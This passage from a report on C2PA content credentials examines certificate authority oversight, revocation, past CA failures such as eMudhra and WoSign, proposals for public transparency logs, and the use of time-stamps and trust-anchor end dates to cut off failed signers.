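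Because the certificates are short-lived, C2PA can stop a product without relying on validators to check for revocation. If C2PA withdraws its approval, CAs stop issuing certificates for the product, and its last Level 2 certificates expire within 90 days. After that, validators will not trust new signatures from the product. But until the certificates expire, anyone misusing a key can still sign forgeries, and those with a time-stamp stay valid afterwards.

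### What a CA promises

TrustAsia's practice statement implements C2PA's Certificate Policy, and TrustAsia accepts that the policy prevails wherever the two conflict. Many of TrustAsia's promises resemble a web CA's. It keeps its CA keys in certified hardware modules, and at least three of five key managers must be present to use them. An independent auditor watches it generate the keys. Outside auditors examine it every year against the WebTrust criteria, and it must publish their report within three months of the end of the audit period.

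TrustAsia has to revoke a signer's certificate within 72 hours if, among other circumstances, a compromise of the product is suspected, an attestation fails, there is evidence of misuse, C2PA requests it, or the product's status on C2PA's list changes to "revoked". But code-signing CAs also had a deadline and often left abused certificates in force for weeks or months, so a promise in a practice statement is weak evidence of how quickly a CA will act.

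Three other provisions are less reassuring.

TrustAsia promises to keep a revoked certificate in its CRL and OCSP records until the certificate expires, but not after. For a Level 2 certificate, that could be less than three months. Someone who checks a time-stamped forgery a year later may find no record of the revocation. Code-signing CAs made the same mistake when they deleted revoked certificates from their lists on expiry.

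TrustAsia also expects anyone who relies on a certificate to check whether it has been revoked. Anyone who doesn't check, and so causes a loss to TrustAsia or its customers, may have to compensate them. Yet C2PA lets validators skip the online check, and few people looking at a picture could know that this had happened or that they might be liable for it.

The rules on disclosure are inconsistent. After a security incident, TrustAsia has to find the root cause and share its review with C2PA's Steering Committee and Conformance Task Force, but it has no general duty to publish its incident reviews. It promises to notify those who rely on its certificates if someone steals a CA key, yet a passage on attacks against its systems lets it decide whether to notify the parties concerned. DigiNotar used this kind of discretion to stay silent for six weeks.

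### How the web handled eMudhra

A recent failure shows how much of the web's oversight happens in public. On 17 October 2026, someone called Wayne reported to the root programs that the private keys of eight intermediate CAs belonging to eMudhra, an Indian CA, were compromised. As proof, Wayne signed the message "We have a problem here" with all eight keys. Anyone who held the keys could have issued certificates for any website.

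According to *eMudhra Intermediate CA Compromise* (2026), a site set up to explain the incident, Firefox and Chrome blocked the certificates the same day. Apple followed on 19 October and Microsoft on 20 October. Apple lists the 12 website-related certificates it blocked in *About the compromised eMudhra intermediate CAs* (2026) and says it also blocked one of eMudhra's roots on 23 October. Anyone can follow the case in Mozilla's bug tracker, under *Private key compromise of eMudhra Intermediate Certificates* (2026).

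Routine oversight contributed little to the speed of this response. eMudhra had generated the keys incorrectly in April 2025, and from then on anyone could have worked out the private keys from the public certificates. An outsider reported the error eighteen months later. Even after the browsers had acted, some command-line tools remained exposed because they ignore revocation data. Many C2PA validators would be exposed in the same way.

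The web's root programs share information through the Common CA Database (CCADB), where CAs disclose their audits and policies. Under CCADB rules, CAs must also disclose incidents and assess themselves every year, and a CA that breaks the rules risks removal. The Chrome Root Program selects CAs on the basis of such public, verified information. The C2PA column below relies on TrustAsia's practice statement for the duties of CAs:

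| | Web | C2PA |
|---|---|---|
| Outside audit | Yearly, for every CA | Yearly for the CA, but not for the products it certifies |
| Incident reports | Public | The CA shares them with C2PA |
| Shared database | CCADB, with audits, policies and incidents | Public lists of CAs, time-stamping authorities and products |
| Power to remove | Each root program decides for its own software | C2PA decides for everyone who uses its list |
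| Record of removals | DigiNotar, Symantec, Entrust and others | Nikon revoked its own certificates |

When C2PA removes a CA from its single list, every up-to-date validator that follows the list stops trusting that CA. On the web, each root program decides separately, and Microsoft took three days longer than Mozilla to block eMudhra. But separate programs also mean that any one of them can act if the others hesitate. A conforming validator has to use C2PA's list, so its maker can't simply drop a CA that C2PA keeps.

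### Are products certified without a technical review?

Golaszewski and colleagues write that the program "certifies products without technical review or defined requirements". In their shorter paper, they explain that certification rests largely on what companies report about themselves and that nobody examines a product's functions or source code. But C2PA tells the public that products meet "stringent technical and security requirements" and that the program's administrators vet them.

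Both descriptions can be accurate, because a reviewer can read a security document closely, ask hard questions about it and reject a weak application without ever handling the camera. SSL.com's guide for applicants calls the steps a technical evaluation and a security evaluation, but the only concrete task it describes for the security evaluation is filling in C2PA's template.

C2PA publishes security requirements for generators at each assurance level, so the charge that there are no defined requirements is overstated for them. The full study examined version 0.1 of the program, which may explain the stronger wording. The criticism is fairer for validators. According to the shorter paper, the program sets no security requirements for them, and two certified validators contradicted each other about the Nikon forgery.

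Perry said C2PA started this way because auditing products is complicated, it wanted to launch quickly, and it had no way to check compliance. "We don't have the mechanisms in place to hold organizations accountable", he said shortly before the launch, according to Trust over IP. He expected independent attestation, software for testing products, and higher assurance levels to follow.

There is a reasonable case for self-assertion. C2PA had already published its standard and had no control over how anyone implemented or used it. Self-assertion at least made each company sign an agreement and put its security design in writing, so C2PA has grounds to act if the description is false. Waiting for a full audit scheme would have left the interim list in place for longer.

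However, self-assertion is least effective at catching faults the maker doesn't know about. Nikon presumably believed its camera was sound when it released the feature and would have asserted that. A photographer with two cameras found the flaw in about a week. Golaszewski and colleagues were still asking for independent security audits of certified products in April 2026, ten months after the program opened.

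### Who would remove a large signer?

C2PA can remove a signer by changing a product's status, which obliges CAs to revoke the product's certificates, or by taking a CA off the trust list. Many validators do not check for revocation, so changing a product's status may have little immediate effect. Taking a CA off the list is more certain to work but affects every product that uses that CA.

C2PA could also lower a product's maximum assurance level. CAs would then have to stop issuing Level 2 certificates for it, and existing ones would expire within 90 days. This would suit a product that is still useful but less secure than its maker had claimed.

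The motive to remove a signer is a harder problem. Google and Mozilla could remove Symantec with little harm to themselves because they didn't depend on it for much, though Google made an exception that protected its own certificates. C2PA's members include Google and Adobe, which also make AI generators. The companies deciding whether to remove a major phone or editing program could be its maker's partners, and could include the maker itself.

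These roles overlap closely at Google. One of its employees, Sherif Hanna, co-chaired the Conformance Task Force with Yogesh Deshpande of the chip designer Arm when the program opened. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *Raising the bar for trust* names both co-chairs and reports that Google's Pixel 10 was the first device to reach the highest level. Buchanan quotes Google as saying that only Android currently allows a mobile app to reach Level 2.

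None of this shows that C2PA favoured Google. Companies that build secure phones probably also know the most about assessing them. But Buchanan's forged photograph came from that same camera app, and he reported the weaknesses behind it at least 90 days before publishing. A task force co-chaired by a Google employee would find it awkward to decide whether the app should keep its rating.

Members also have reasons to be strict. A scandal over one camera could discredit everyone's credentials, and competitors have little reason to protect a rival with lax practices. These motives are strongest when the offender is small. Similarly, browser makers removed DigiNotar, a small certificate authority, far more quickly than Symantec, one of the largest.

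The best-documented withdrawal of C2PA certificates so far was voluntary. In September 2025 Nikon suspended its own service and announced that it would revoke the certificates. Neither Wondrasek nor Golaszewski and colleagues, who both discuss the case, mention any product or CA that C2PA removed against the owner's will. The program was less than a year old when they wrote, so C2PA may not have needed to do this yet. Without a known case, nobody knows how C2PA would treat a large member that refused to cooperate.

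A newsroom or social network that doubts C2PA's judgement can apply its own stricter policy. IPTC (2026), a standards body for news media, also keeps a separate Verified News Publisher List, which contains the individual certificates of publishers it has verified. IPTC can therefore remove one publisher without affecting any other, which is not possible with a list of CAs. But it vouches for a publisher's identity, not for the security of its photographers' cameras.

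### What the law requires of a failed signer

Lawmakers have focused mostly on getting AI companies to label their output, and much less on what should happen when a signer fails.

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of generative AI to mark synthetic content in a machine-readable way. The marking must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, as far as is technically feasible. A code of practice sets out how companies can comply, and its first draft, from December 2025, combined signed metadata with watermarks. Masnick (2026), on the news site Techdirt, attributes Anthropic's watermarking of AI-generated text to the Act's marking rules.

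Article 50 sets no deadline for reporting a stolen key, and it does not require anyone to revoke the certificate or require validators to check for revocation. A regulator could still argue that a label signed with a stolen key is not "reliable". Reporting and revocation duties would do little for AI labels, because forgers usually remove the label.

California's AI Transparency Act comes closer to regulating failure, because it sets a deadline for dealing with a negligent company. It requires large AI providers to embed a hidden disclosure in the images, video and audio they generate, and to require their licensees to do the same. If a provider learns that a licensee has disabled the disclosure, it must revoke the licence within 96 hours. However, the deadline applies to the licence to use the AI system, not to a signing certificate.

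California extended the act in 2025 to require large platforms to look for provenance data and let users see it from 2027, and makers of new cameras and phones to offer such data from 2028. The act does not require platforms to check whether a signer's certificate is still valid, so more people may see credentials from failed signers unless platforms check anyway.

The EU has gone furthest in regulating trust anchors, through its eIDAS regulation on electronic identity and trust services. A 2024 revision requires browsers to recognise certain website certificates from CAs that member states supervise. Before its adoption, hundreds of security researchers objected that this requirement would keep browsers from removing a CA they no longer trusted. Under the final text, a browser maker can take precautionary measures if it has substantiated concerns about a security breach, but it has to notify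 the authorities. If the supervisor then lets the CA keep its status, it can ask the browser maker to end the measures.

The DigiNotar case gives the objection some support, since the Dutch government won a brief exemption for certificates that proved unsafe. The new rule applies to websites and does not bind media validators, but C2PA (2025) cites the EU's trusted lists as one of the established models for its own. A similar rule for media would move the final decision on some signers from C2PA to a government, which would remove one conflict of interest and possibly create another.

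eIDAS also requires providers of trust services to report serious security breaches to their supervisor within 24 hours. This could apply to a European time-stamping authority or CA, but probably not to a camera maker that signs with its own keys. For most signers, then, the duty to report and repair a failure comes from contracts with C2PA and the CA. TrustAsia notes that the law of Delaware governs the Certificate Policy, so a dispute over it could end up in a court there.

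### What auditors should test

The failures of web CAs and of Nikon support changing C2PA's audit so that an auditor tests the product itself, at least at Level 2. For a camera, this would mean giving an independent laboratory a few weeks to try to make it sign a picture it had not taken. Such a test might well have caught Nikon's flaw. It could not prove a camera was secure, and it would have to be repeated after major firmware updates, because Nikon introduced its flaw in one.

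Validators are much easier to test. C2PA could publish a set of files with known defects and require every validator to give the right answer for each. The set should include a signature from a revoked certificate, a replaced time-stamp, and an altered location that the signature doesn't cover. C2PA would first have to decide the right answers, since its specification currently lets validators ignore some of these defects.

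Auditors should check every certificate a CA issues instead of a sample. Suppose a CA serves one million phones at Level 2. Each phone needs a new certificate at least every 90 days, so the CA issues more than four million a year. A random sample of 100 would have about one chance in 40,000 of including a particular forgery. But TrustAsia keeps a record of every certificate, and the name on each has to match C2PA's product list exactly, so a program could check them all against the list.

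This comparison would not expose a forged certificate in the name of a real product. To find one, the phone maker would have to compare the CA's records with its own record of which phones had requested certificates. DigiNotar had a similar daily test, but it was not working when the company needed it. An auditor should therefore also plant a false entry and see whether anyone responds to the alarm.

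Auditors would be more independent if the CAs and manufacturers they examine did not choose them. C2PA plans to charge fees for the program and could use some of the money to assign auditors itself. It could also require companies to publish incident reports by a fixed deadline, with a short delay where publication would help attackers. Members should not vote on the removal of their own products. Some of the votes could go to news agencies, archives and other organisations that rely on credentials but do not sell products that create them.

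The cost of testing would fall hardest on small developers. C2PA could keep self-assertion for Level 1, with random checks, and begin laboratory tests with the few phone makers, camera makers and AI services that sign the most files. Those signers would also be the hardest to remove later.

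## Could a public log expose misused signing certificates for media?

An auditor can compare a CA's records with a phone maker's only if both companies hand them over. On the web, anyone can look for false certificates, because CAs publish the certificates they issue in Certificate Transparency logs. A similar log for media could expose false certificates from a hacked or careless CA. It would not expose a stolen camera key or a camera that someone had tricked into signing fake media, because in those cases the certificate is genuine.

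CAs already keep most of the necessary records but don't publish them. TrustAsia describes a closed database of every certificate issued under its C2PA roots, listing each one's serial number, product name, validity dates and revocation status. It counts delivering a certificate to the customer as publishing it, and notifies nobody else. It promises to keep each record for only a year after the certificate expires. But it does not treat the contents of certificates as confidential, so its privacy rules would not stop it from publishing them.

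### Certificates, manifests and trust lists

A log could record the certificates that CAs issue to claim generators, the manifests that those generators sign, or the changes C2PA makes to its trust lists. Each would expose different failures:

| | Certificates | Manifests | Trust-list changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacked CA | Yes, if the product's maker checks | Sometimes, if the supposed signer checks | No |
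| Careless CA | Often | Rarely | No, but the log would show how C2PA responded |
| Stolen device key | No | Sometimes, if the owner has a full list of what the key signed | No |
| Deceived camera | No | No | No |
| Who could notice | Product makers, C2PA, researchers | AI services and publishers | CAs, researchers, makers of validators |
| What it reveals about users | When devices received certificates, and perhaps which photos belong together | When people made pictures, and possibly where | Nothing |

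Suppose an intruder takes over a CA on C2PA's list and issues a certificate in the name of a popular camera app. If validators accept only certificates with a log's receipt, the intruder has to log the forged one. Anyone could then compare the certificate with C2PA's public list of conforming products. This would catch many careless mistakes, but if the intruder copied the right details, the app's maker would still have to spot the forgery.

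Outsiders could also catch some of these forgeries if C2PA's product list named the CAs that each product uses. For example, Google runs its own CAs for the Pixel 10's camera app (Lynch and Hanna, 2025, *How Pixel and Android are bringing a new level of trust*), so anyone could then spot a Pixel certificate from a different CA. This would not help if the intruder had taken over Google's CA.

A log of manifests could expose a stolen key if the key's owner has a record of everything they signed with it. An AI service with such a record could search the log for manifests that carry its signature but that it never made. A phone could do the same for its owner's photographs, but the owner may be the forger. The log would not expose a fake image that a camera was tricked into signing, such as the picture of a pug flying a jet signed by a Nikon camera, because its entry would look like any other.

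A log of trust-list changes would be the easiest to build, because C2PA already keeps its list in a public repository on GitHub. Git links each change to the previous one by a hash, so anyone with an older copy can detect a rewritten history. A signed log could also show that a particular validator received the same list as everyone else, which Git cannot. C2PA could also record the reason for each change and, like the web's CCADB, list the intermediate CAs under each anchor.

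### The size of a log for a billion pictures a day

If cameras and AI services signed a billion pictures a day, a log with one entry for each would grow by 365 billion entries a year. After one year, an inclusion proof would need 39 hashes (log₂ of 365 billion is about 38.4), or 1,248 bytes. After ten years at the same rate, it would need 42 hashes, or 1,344 bytes.

Goedecke writes on a personal blog that C2PA data adds tens or hundreds of kilobytes to each file. A proof of this size would therefore make little difference to the file size.

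A certificate log could be much smaller than a manifest log, depending on how often signers replace their certificates:

| Certificates issued | Entries a year | Hashes in a proof | Size of proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| One a year for each of 10,000 products | 10,000 | 14 | 448 bytes |
| One every 90 days for each of a billion phones | About 4 billion | 32 | 1,024 bytes |
| One for each of a billion pictures a day | 365 billion | 39 | 1,248 bytes |

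Both extremes exist today. SSL.com's free plan, described in *Sign content credentials that travel with every photo, video and document*, includes one certificate that lasts a year. The Pixel 10 uses a new key and certificate for every photograph, so a log of its certificates would grow as fast as a log of its photographs.

The largest of these logs would be hard to run. It would have to accept about 11,600 entries a second, about 67 times the rate at which the web's logs received records in 2022. DigiCert's Nessie log broke down at 880 million entries, which this log would reach in less than a day. If each entry took a kilobyte, someone monitoring the log would download a terabyte a day, or about 93 megabits a second. A phone maker could easily handle that, but most volunteers could not.

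Signed pictures are also still rare online. IPTC's *C2PA content credentials* reports that 15 of the 6,845 images it had analysed by July 2026, or 0.22%, contained a manifest. Websites often strip manifests, so cameras sign many more pictures than this suggests, but C2PA has time to start with a small log and expand it.

### Who would recognise a false entry?

Storing log entries is much easier than finding someone who can tell a false entry from a real one. A product maker can check the entries for its certificates because it can list the ones its devices requested. Even a daily count would help. If the log showed 1,000,010 new certificates for a camera app in one day and the maker's phones had requested 1,000,000, the other ten would need an explanation.

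The maker should keep its count on a different system from the CA's, or an intruder could change both. This matters most for a company like Google, which is both the maker and the CA. Google's CAs do not record users' accounts or IP addresses, but the company could count certificates or keep a list of public keys without them.

Photographs have no such list, so no program could pick out one forged picture of a flooded polling station from a day's billion entries.

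News publishers are in a better position because IPTC's rules for its list of verified publishers bar any two organisations on the list from using the same name in their certificates, and each certificate may be used to sign only for its own organisation. A publisher can therefore recognise a certificate it never ordered, much as a website owner can. It also knows what it has published, so it could check a log of manifests for stories it did not produce.

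Makers and publishers would also have to check the log, which Cloudflare failed to do for the 1.1.1.1 certificates. C2PA could make monitoring a condition of approval for large product makers.

### Logs for software and messaging

Sigstore, a free signing service for open-source software, records both certificates and signatures in public logs. A developer signs in with an existing account, such as one from Google or GitHub, and Sigstore's CA issues a certificate that lasts ten minutes. The developer's software then signs the program. Developers can search the logs for signatures made in their name. Sigstore shows that a log can work with very short-lived certificates, but also that it can reduce users' privacy, because a developer's email address may remain in the log permanently.

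Sigstore's experience also suggests putting the log's receipt inside the certificate. Its CA can provide the receipt separately, but if the signing software doesn't store it, people who verify the program later cannot check the receipt. C2PA manifests pass through many programs, so a separate receipt could easily get lost.

Messaging apps use logs for a different purpose, called key transparency. An app gets a contact's public key from the company's server, so someone who hacked the server could substitute their own key and read the messages. WhatsApp and Apple's iMessage therefore keep logs of users' keys. Each user's device can check automatically that the log contains the right keys for its owner, and the logs are designed to avoid publishing a list of users.

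This check solves the problem that Cloudflare had because it does not depend on a person reading alerts. A similar check would be harder to build for cameras. A false key for a WhatsApp user appears under that user's account, where the user's phone can find it. A false certificate for the Pixel camera app is not tied to a particular phone, so every real phone could check its own certificates and find nothing wrong.

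SCITT (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency and Trust) is the closest fit for manifests. The IETF, an Internet standards body, designed it mainly for software. A manufacturer might publish a signed statement about how it built a program, and a security company might add one about a flaw. A transparency service records the statements, and users of the program can check them there.

A service built on the IETF's draft SCITT architecture could preserve evidence of who signed a false picture and when. It can also expose a company that tells different customers different things, but it cannot verify that a picture of a flood shows a real one. The draft's claim that parties "cannot lie about the information that they publish without it being detected" is therefore too optimistic for media.

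### Has anyone built a log for media?

Early work on signed media included logging. *AMP* (2020), a design for authenticating media through provenance, had a ledger for manifests. A cloud service would record a manifest and return a signed receipt. People could also search a separate database for a file's manifest, using a hash of the whole file or of its parts. This would help when a website had removed the manifest.

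C2PA does not require a public log of signing certificates. *Content Credentials & the C2PA* (Parsons and Rosenthol, 2024) lists among C2PA's design goals that it should allow ledgers and cloud storage but not require them. The slides also mention a C2PA task force on ledgers and name SCITT among the extensions to the standard. These ideas mostly concern storing manifests, and they do not describe a public log for catching false certificates.

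There does not seem to be a working log of C2PA signing certificates, or a detailed public proposal for one. The Certificate Policy probably does not require logging. TrustAsia wrote its practice statement to follow the policy, and the statement mentions only the private database. Its certificate template has no field for a log's receipt.

### Privacy, offline cameras and failed logs

Privacy is the most serious objection. Google gives every Pixel photograph its own certificate so that nobody can link two pictures by their keys. Pixel phones can sign without a connection, so they presumably collect certificates in advance. If a public log listed each phone's batch together, anyone could guess that pictures with neighbouring certificates came from the same person. A CA could reduce this risk by shuffling certificates from many phones before submitting them.

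Manifests are more sensitive, because they can contain a location, a thumbnail or an AI prompt. World Privacy Forum's *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA* points out that not all creators want to be identified. A log could store only a hash of each manifest, but then an AI service could not find the entries made in its name. Adding the signer's name would let the service find them, but for cameras it would leave a permanent public record of when people took pictures, including ones they never published.

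Offline cameras are an obstacle to logging manifests, but not to logging certificates. A phone has to be online to get a certificate, so the CA can log the certificate then and include the receipt. A manifest signed offline could not be logged until the device reconnected. C2PA's implementation guidance lets a device that was offline add a time-stamp later, and a log receipt could be added the same way. Until then, a validator could not tell an honest photographer without a signal from a forger who was avoiding the log.

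A certificate log would also help check dates from offline phones. The Pixel 10 time-stamps its own photographs, using a protected clock that keeps running as long as the phone stays on. An attacker who broke this protection might use the same device to sign a forgery and give it a false date. If CAs had to log certificates before issuing them, the log would show the earliest date the phone could have signed the picture.

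A log gives viewers another organisation to depend on, and its operator could fail or show different entries to different people. But the operator cannot issue certificates, and requiring receipts from two independent operators, as browsers do, would make a certificate harder to hide.

Log failures would matter for longer than they do on the web, where certificates expire within months. Someone may want to check a photograph twenty years after its log has closed. A signed promise from the log would then be weak evidence, because someone could have stolen the log's key in the meantime. Archives should keep copies of closed logs and their final signed roots, so a validator can check a proof without the operator's help.

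### Which log should come first?

The certificate log is worth building first because it addresses failures that have happened repeatedly on the web, product makers can recognise false entries in it, and it reveals much less about users than a manifest log. C2PA could improve its record of trust-list changes at the same time for very little money, but that record would not show a false certificate issued by a CA already on the list.

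C2PA could first require log receipts for the certificates of intermediate CAs, time-stamping authorities and AI services, which need few certificates and can each affect a huge number of files. It would soon have to include phones, because a forger who wants a picture to pass as a photograph would choose a type of certificate that needed no receipt.

Validators would also have to require the receipts. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* describes the same goal for the web, where software would eventually refuse any certificate missing from the logs. A validator can check a receipt inside a certificate without contacting anyone, so the privacy objection to online revocation checks does not apply. TrustAsia's signing certificates last at most 366 days. If other CAs have the same limit, every signing certificate in use could have a receipt about a year after C2PA introduced the rule. Older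 photographs would need an exemption based on their time-stamps.

The log would only find false certificates. CAs would still have to revoke them, and validators would still have to check for the revocation.

A manifest log makes sense later, as a voluntary service for AI companies and news publishers. They can keep complete lists of what they sign. Logging their pictures would also expose less about private individuals, because most of those pictures are made on company systems or meant for publication.

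## How could a failed signer be cut off without discarding its honest work?

A public log might reveal that a CA has issued false certificates, but C2PA would still have to decide how to treat everything signed under that CA. If C2PA deletes the CA's trust anchor, validators stop trusting years of honest photographs. If it lets validators keep trusting older pictures, they will also accept any forgery that carries an old date. Browser makers could phase out Symantec over 21 months because website owners replaced their certificates in the meantime, but a photographer cannot have the camera sign last year's pictures again.

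### Start and end dates for trust anchors

Version 2.3 of the C2PA specification addresses this problem by recommending that each signer's trust anchor on a validator's list have a start date and, once trust in it has ended, an end date. The validator uses the anchor only if the picture's time-stamp falls between these dates. If a picture has no time-stamp, the validator uses the current time instead.

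Suppose an intruder breaks into a CA on 1 March and C2PA finds out on 1 May. Someone checks five pictures in July, and all their certificates are still valid:

| Picture | C2PA deletes the anchor | End date 1 March | End date 1 May |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, February, time-stamped | Rejected | Accepted | Accepted |
| Honest, February, no time-stamp | Rejected | Rejected | Rejected |
| Honest, April, time-stamped | Rejected | Rejected | Accepted |
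| Forged in April, honest time-stamp | Rejected | Rejected | Accepted |
| Forged in June, false time-stamp from February | Rejected | Accepted | Accepted |

The end date of 1 March gives the best result, though it invalidates two honest pictures. It works because C2PA knows when the break-in happened and most of the time-stamps are accurate. If investigators cannot date the break-in, C2PA faces the same trade-off that CAs face with signed malware. No end date can stop the last forgery, because its time-stamp is false.

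C2PA might also want to restore a CA that has repaired its systems. The restored CA should start again with a new anchor. The specification describes a list of anchor entries, each with its own dates, so the old anchor could presumably appear twice with a gap between their dates, but an intruder could issue a certificate during the gap and use it after trust resumes.

### WoSign's certificates from a Sunday in December

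The Chinese CA WoSign showed that a signer can escape a deadline by falsifying dates. In 2015 the web was abandoning SHA-1, a hash function that was too weak. CAs had to stop issuing SHA-1 certificates on 1 January 2016, and browsers enforced the ban by rejecting any with a start date on or after that day. But a CA writes the start date itself, and Mozilla's *WoSign and StartCom* explains that the cryptography doesn't tie that date to the day the CA made the certificate.

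Mozilla found 62 SHA-1 certificates from WoSign with start dates on Sunday, 20 December 2015, at times spread across all 24 hours. WoSign's staff normally issued certificates of this type by hand on working days, with a visible gap for lunch.

Six of them also contained timestamps from Certificate Transparency logs, which were 10 to 28 days later than the start dates. A CA must have a log's timestamp before it can sign a certificate that contains it, so WoSign had clearly backdated these six. Mozilla's *CA/WoSign Issues* lists one dated 20 December with a log timestamp from 18 January. Among WoSign's 898 Extended Validation certificates with log timestamps, no others had a gap of more than 51 hours.

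WoSign had included the timestamps only because Chrome required them before it would display a company's name. For the other 56 certificates, the evidence was circumstantial. Alkemade (2016), who had analysed the pattern, feared it was impossible to prove cryptographically that those certificates did not exist on their stated dates.

WoSign at first admitted fault only for the six, which it blamed on delays and a software bug, and for two others that a researcher had obtained by experimenting with its systems. WoSign later admitted to backdating 64, according to the PKI Consortium (2016). The extra two may be certificates from StartCom, an Israeli CA that WoSign had bought without telling Mozilla. One StartCom certificate also had a start date of 20 December, but it first appeared in a public log on 8 June 2016, the day after the customer's old certificate expired. Google (2016) concluded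 that WoSign had broken the rules knowingly and intentionally.

Mozilla's *Distrusting New WoSign and StartCom Certificates* (2016) nevertheless used a cutoff date, announcing that Firefox would reject certificates from both CAs with start dates after 21 October 2016. The CAs again wrote these dates themselves, and Feisty Duck pointed out that WoSign could in theory backdate new certificates to get round the block. To deter this, Mozilla said it would remove both CAs' anchors immediately and permanently if it discovered any more backdating. It also blocked the known backdated certificates individually.

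In *WoSign and StartCom*, Markham (2016) invited comments on Mozilla's plan. When asked how Mozilla would discover further backdating, he joked that he could not "give away all our secrets". Ayer argued that the CAs should have to use new trust anchors to be readmitted, because undiscovered false certificates might exist under the old ones.

When Chrome removed Entrust in 2024, it decided which certificates to keep trusting based on when a public log had recorded them. C2PA similarly relies on a time-stamping authority (TSA) to date signatures, so the signer cannot simply choose the date. That protection is lost if the signer, or the CA behind it, also controls the TSA.

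### When one company is both CA and TSA

C2PA allows product makers to get time-stamping certificates from CAs that take part in its conformance program. The same company can therefore issue certificates to cameras and to the services that date their pictures. An intruder who controlled both parts of such a company could forge an old picture in three steps:

1. Issue a signing certificate in a real camera's name, with a start date last year.
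2. Issue a time-stamping certificate with a similar start date.
3. Sign the forgery and give it a time-stamp from last year.

All the dates would agree and would fall before any end date C2PA was likely to choose. C2PA's rules provide no end dates for TSA anchors, and adding them would not help here, because the validator would have to compare the end date with a time-stamp from the same failed TSA.

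C2PA could remove the TSA's anchor altogether, but validators would then ignore every time-stamp under it. Any authentic photograph that relied on one of these time-stamps would fail validation once its signing certificate expired, even if neither the camera nor its CA was at fault. The failure of a popular TSA could therefore do more damage than the failure of a camera maker.

Each Google Pixel 10 time-stamps its own photographs with a protected clock, separate from the one the user can change (Google, 2025). But anyone who broke the phone's protections could misuse both the signing key and the clock.

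An honest CA would still limit the damage, because the time-stamp has to fall within the signing certificate's validity period. With a 90-day certificate, someone who controlled only the phone could backdate a picture by at most 90 days.

IETF's *CPP Core* (2026), a draft design for signing pictures at capture, instead requires a time-stamp from an outside time-stamping authority. C2PA could combine the two approaches by letting a phone date a picture offline and requiring an outside time-stamp when it reconnects. Validators could insist on the outside time-stamp for pictures signed shortly before an anchor's end date, but honest photographers who stayed offline too long would lose their credentials.

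### Sending revocations to every validator

An end date on an anchor affects every product under the CA. When only one camera or AI service has failed, revoking its certificates does less damage, but today's validators may skip the check. Golaszewski and colleagues recommend making strict revocation checks mandatory, with methods that protect privacy. One way to do this would be to send the data to validators in advance, as Firefox does for websites:

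1. Each CA gives C2PA its complete list of revoked certificates, including the date from which each revocation applies.
2. C2PA combines the lists, signs the result and publishes it every day.
3. Validators download the list and report a picture as Trusted only if their copy is less than, say, a week old.
4. If a certificate is on the list, the validator compares the revocation date with the picture's time-stamp.

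C2PA could keep a revocation on the combined list after the CA closes, which would avoid the "ghost certificates" that still validate signed malware.

C2PA would have to keep each revocation for as long as anyone might check the picture, and validators would need regular updates. At 20 bytes for a serial number and four for a date, a million revocations would take 24 megabytes. Firefox's method would need much less space, but it requires a list of all certificates, which C2PA does not have without a public log. Validators that are offline for long periods would have to report that they could not check for revocation.

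Mandatory checks help only after somebody has discovered the failure. They would have made every up-to-date validator reject the Nikon forgery soon after Nikon revoked its certificates, but not in the days before Nikon knew about the fault.

### Shorter certificates

C2PA already uses short-lived certificates at its higher assurance level. These limit how long a thief can sign new pictures, even if nobody notices the theft. But they make honest photographs more dependent on time-stamps, which may be part of the reason the Arizona election files failed.

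A certificate that lasted a week would reduce the thief's opportunity further, but it would expire during a photographer's two-week expedition unless the camera could renew it by satellite. A phone that is online every day would hardly be affected. C2PA could therefore set shorter limits for phones and online AI services than for stand-alone cameras.

### One key for each photograph

The Pixel 10 goes beyond short-lived certificates by using each key only once, mainly to protect privacy. The phone's certificate request to Google's CA proves that it comes from a genuine camera app on a secure phone, but does not identify the user.

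Single-use keys let a CA revoke the certificate for one false picture without affecting any honest ones. They also make a stolen key less useful. A thief could still sign many pictures with it, but anyone who saw two different Pixel photographs signed with the same key could tell that it had been misused.

Revoking all of a failed phone's certificates is difficult because the CA would need to know which ones it had issued to that phone, and Google wants to avoid that link. Google says that even it cannot use Content Credentials to link a user's pictures. Paquin (2026), in *Privacy for C2PA signers*, is more cautious, because a CA can always recognise an individual certificate it issued. Google's promise therefore depends partly on which records it chooses not to keep. Keeping that promise more fully also makes Google less able to revoke a bad phone's earlier signatures.

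A flaw affecting a whole phone model would also require many revocations. If a million phones had each signed 1,000 pictures, with a separate certificate for each picture, the revocation list would have a billion entries and take up 24 gigabytes. C2PA could avoid this by letting one entry cover a product and a range of dates. The signing certificate already identifies the product, so a validator could apply the entry without identifying the individual phone. But honest owners of that model would also lose their credentials for those dates.

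Paquin has built prototypes that would hide more. In one, the photographer replaces the certificate with a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a trusted CA issued a valid certificate without revealing its serial number or public key. This could protect someone who documents abuses by a hostile government. But the proof shows only that the certificate was valid when the photographer made the proof. If the CA revoked the certificate later, a validator would have no serial number to look up. A validator could still apply an end date to the CA's anchor if the proof identified the CA, but one variant shows only that the CA belongs to a trusted group.

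### Time-stamps inside and outside the signature

Putting end dates on trust anchors would make C2PA's replaceable time-stamps a more serious problem. If C2PA sets an anchor's end date at 1 March, validators will reject an honest February photograph if somebody has replaced its time-stamp with one from June.

Golaszewski and colleagues would put time-stamped statements inside the signed data. For example, a camera could send a hash of the picture to a TSA, include the returned time-stamp in the claim, sign the claim, and then get the usual time-stamp on the signature. The inner time-stamp shows that the picture existed by a certain date, and nobody can remove it without breaking the signature. The outer time-stamp shows the same for the signature.

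This would not settle every case. A forger could get a time-stamp for a fake picture in February, steal a key in March and sign the picture in June. The result would have the same dates as the honest photograph with the replaced time-stamp. But the forger would have to prepare the picture in advance, so this would not work for a fake of an unexpected flood in May. A validator could treat an inner time-stamp from before the end date as strong evidence, though not proof. The camera would need to contact a TSA twice for each picture, or use its own clock for the inner time-stamp.

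A second time-stamp from an unrelated TSA would protect against a TSA that fails or issues false times. An attacker would need to control both TSAs to backdate a forgery. Validators would have to require both time-stamps and use the later date, since otherwise the attacker could present only the false one.

C2PA's current rules do not support this. If two time-stamps are in the usual place next to the signature, the validator must ignore both. A later manifest can add extra time-stamps, but the validator checks them only if the usual one is missing or invalid, and it stops at the first that passes. An extra time-stamp can therefore keep a genuine photograph valid after its TSA is removed, but it cannot expose a TSA that lied about the date. Requiring two would also double the number of requests to TSAs and add data to every file.

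### Renewing the evidence in archives

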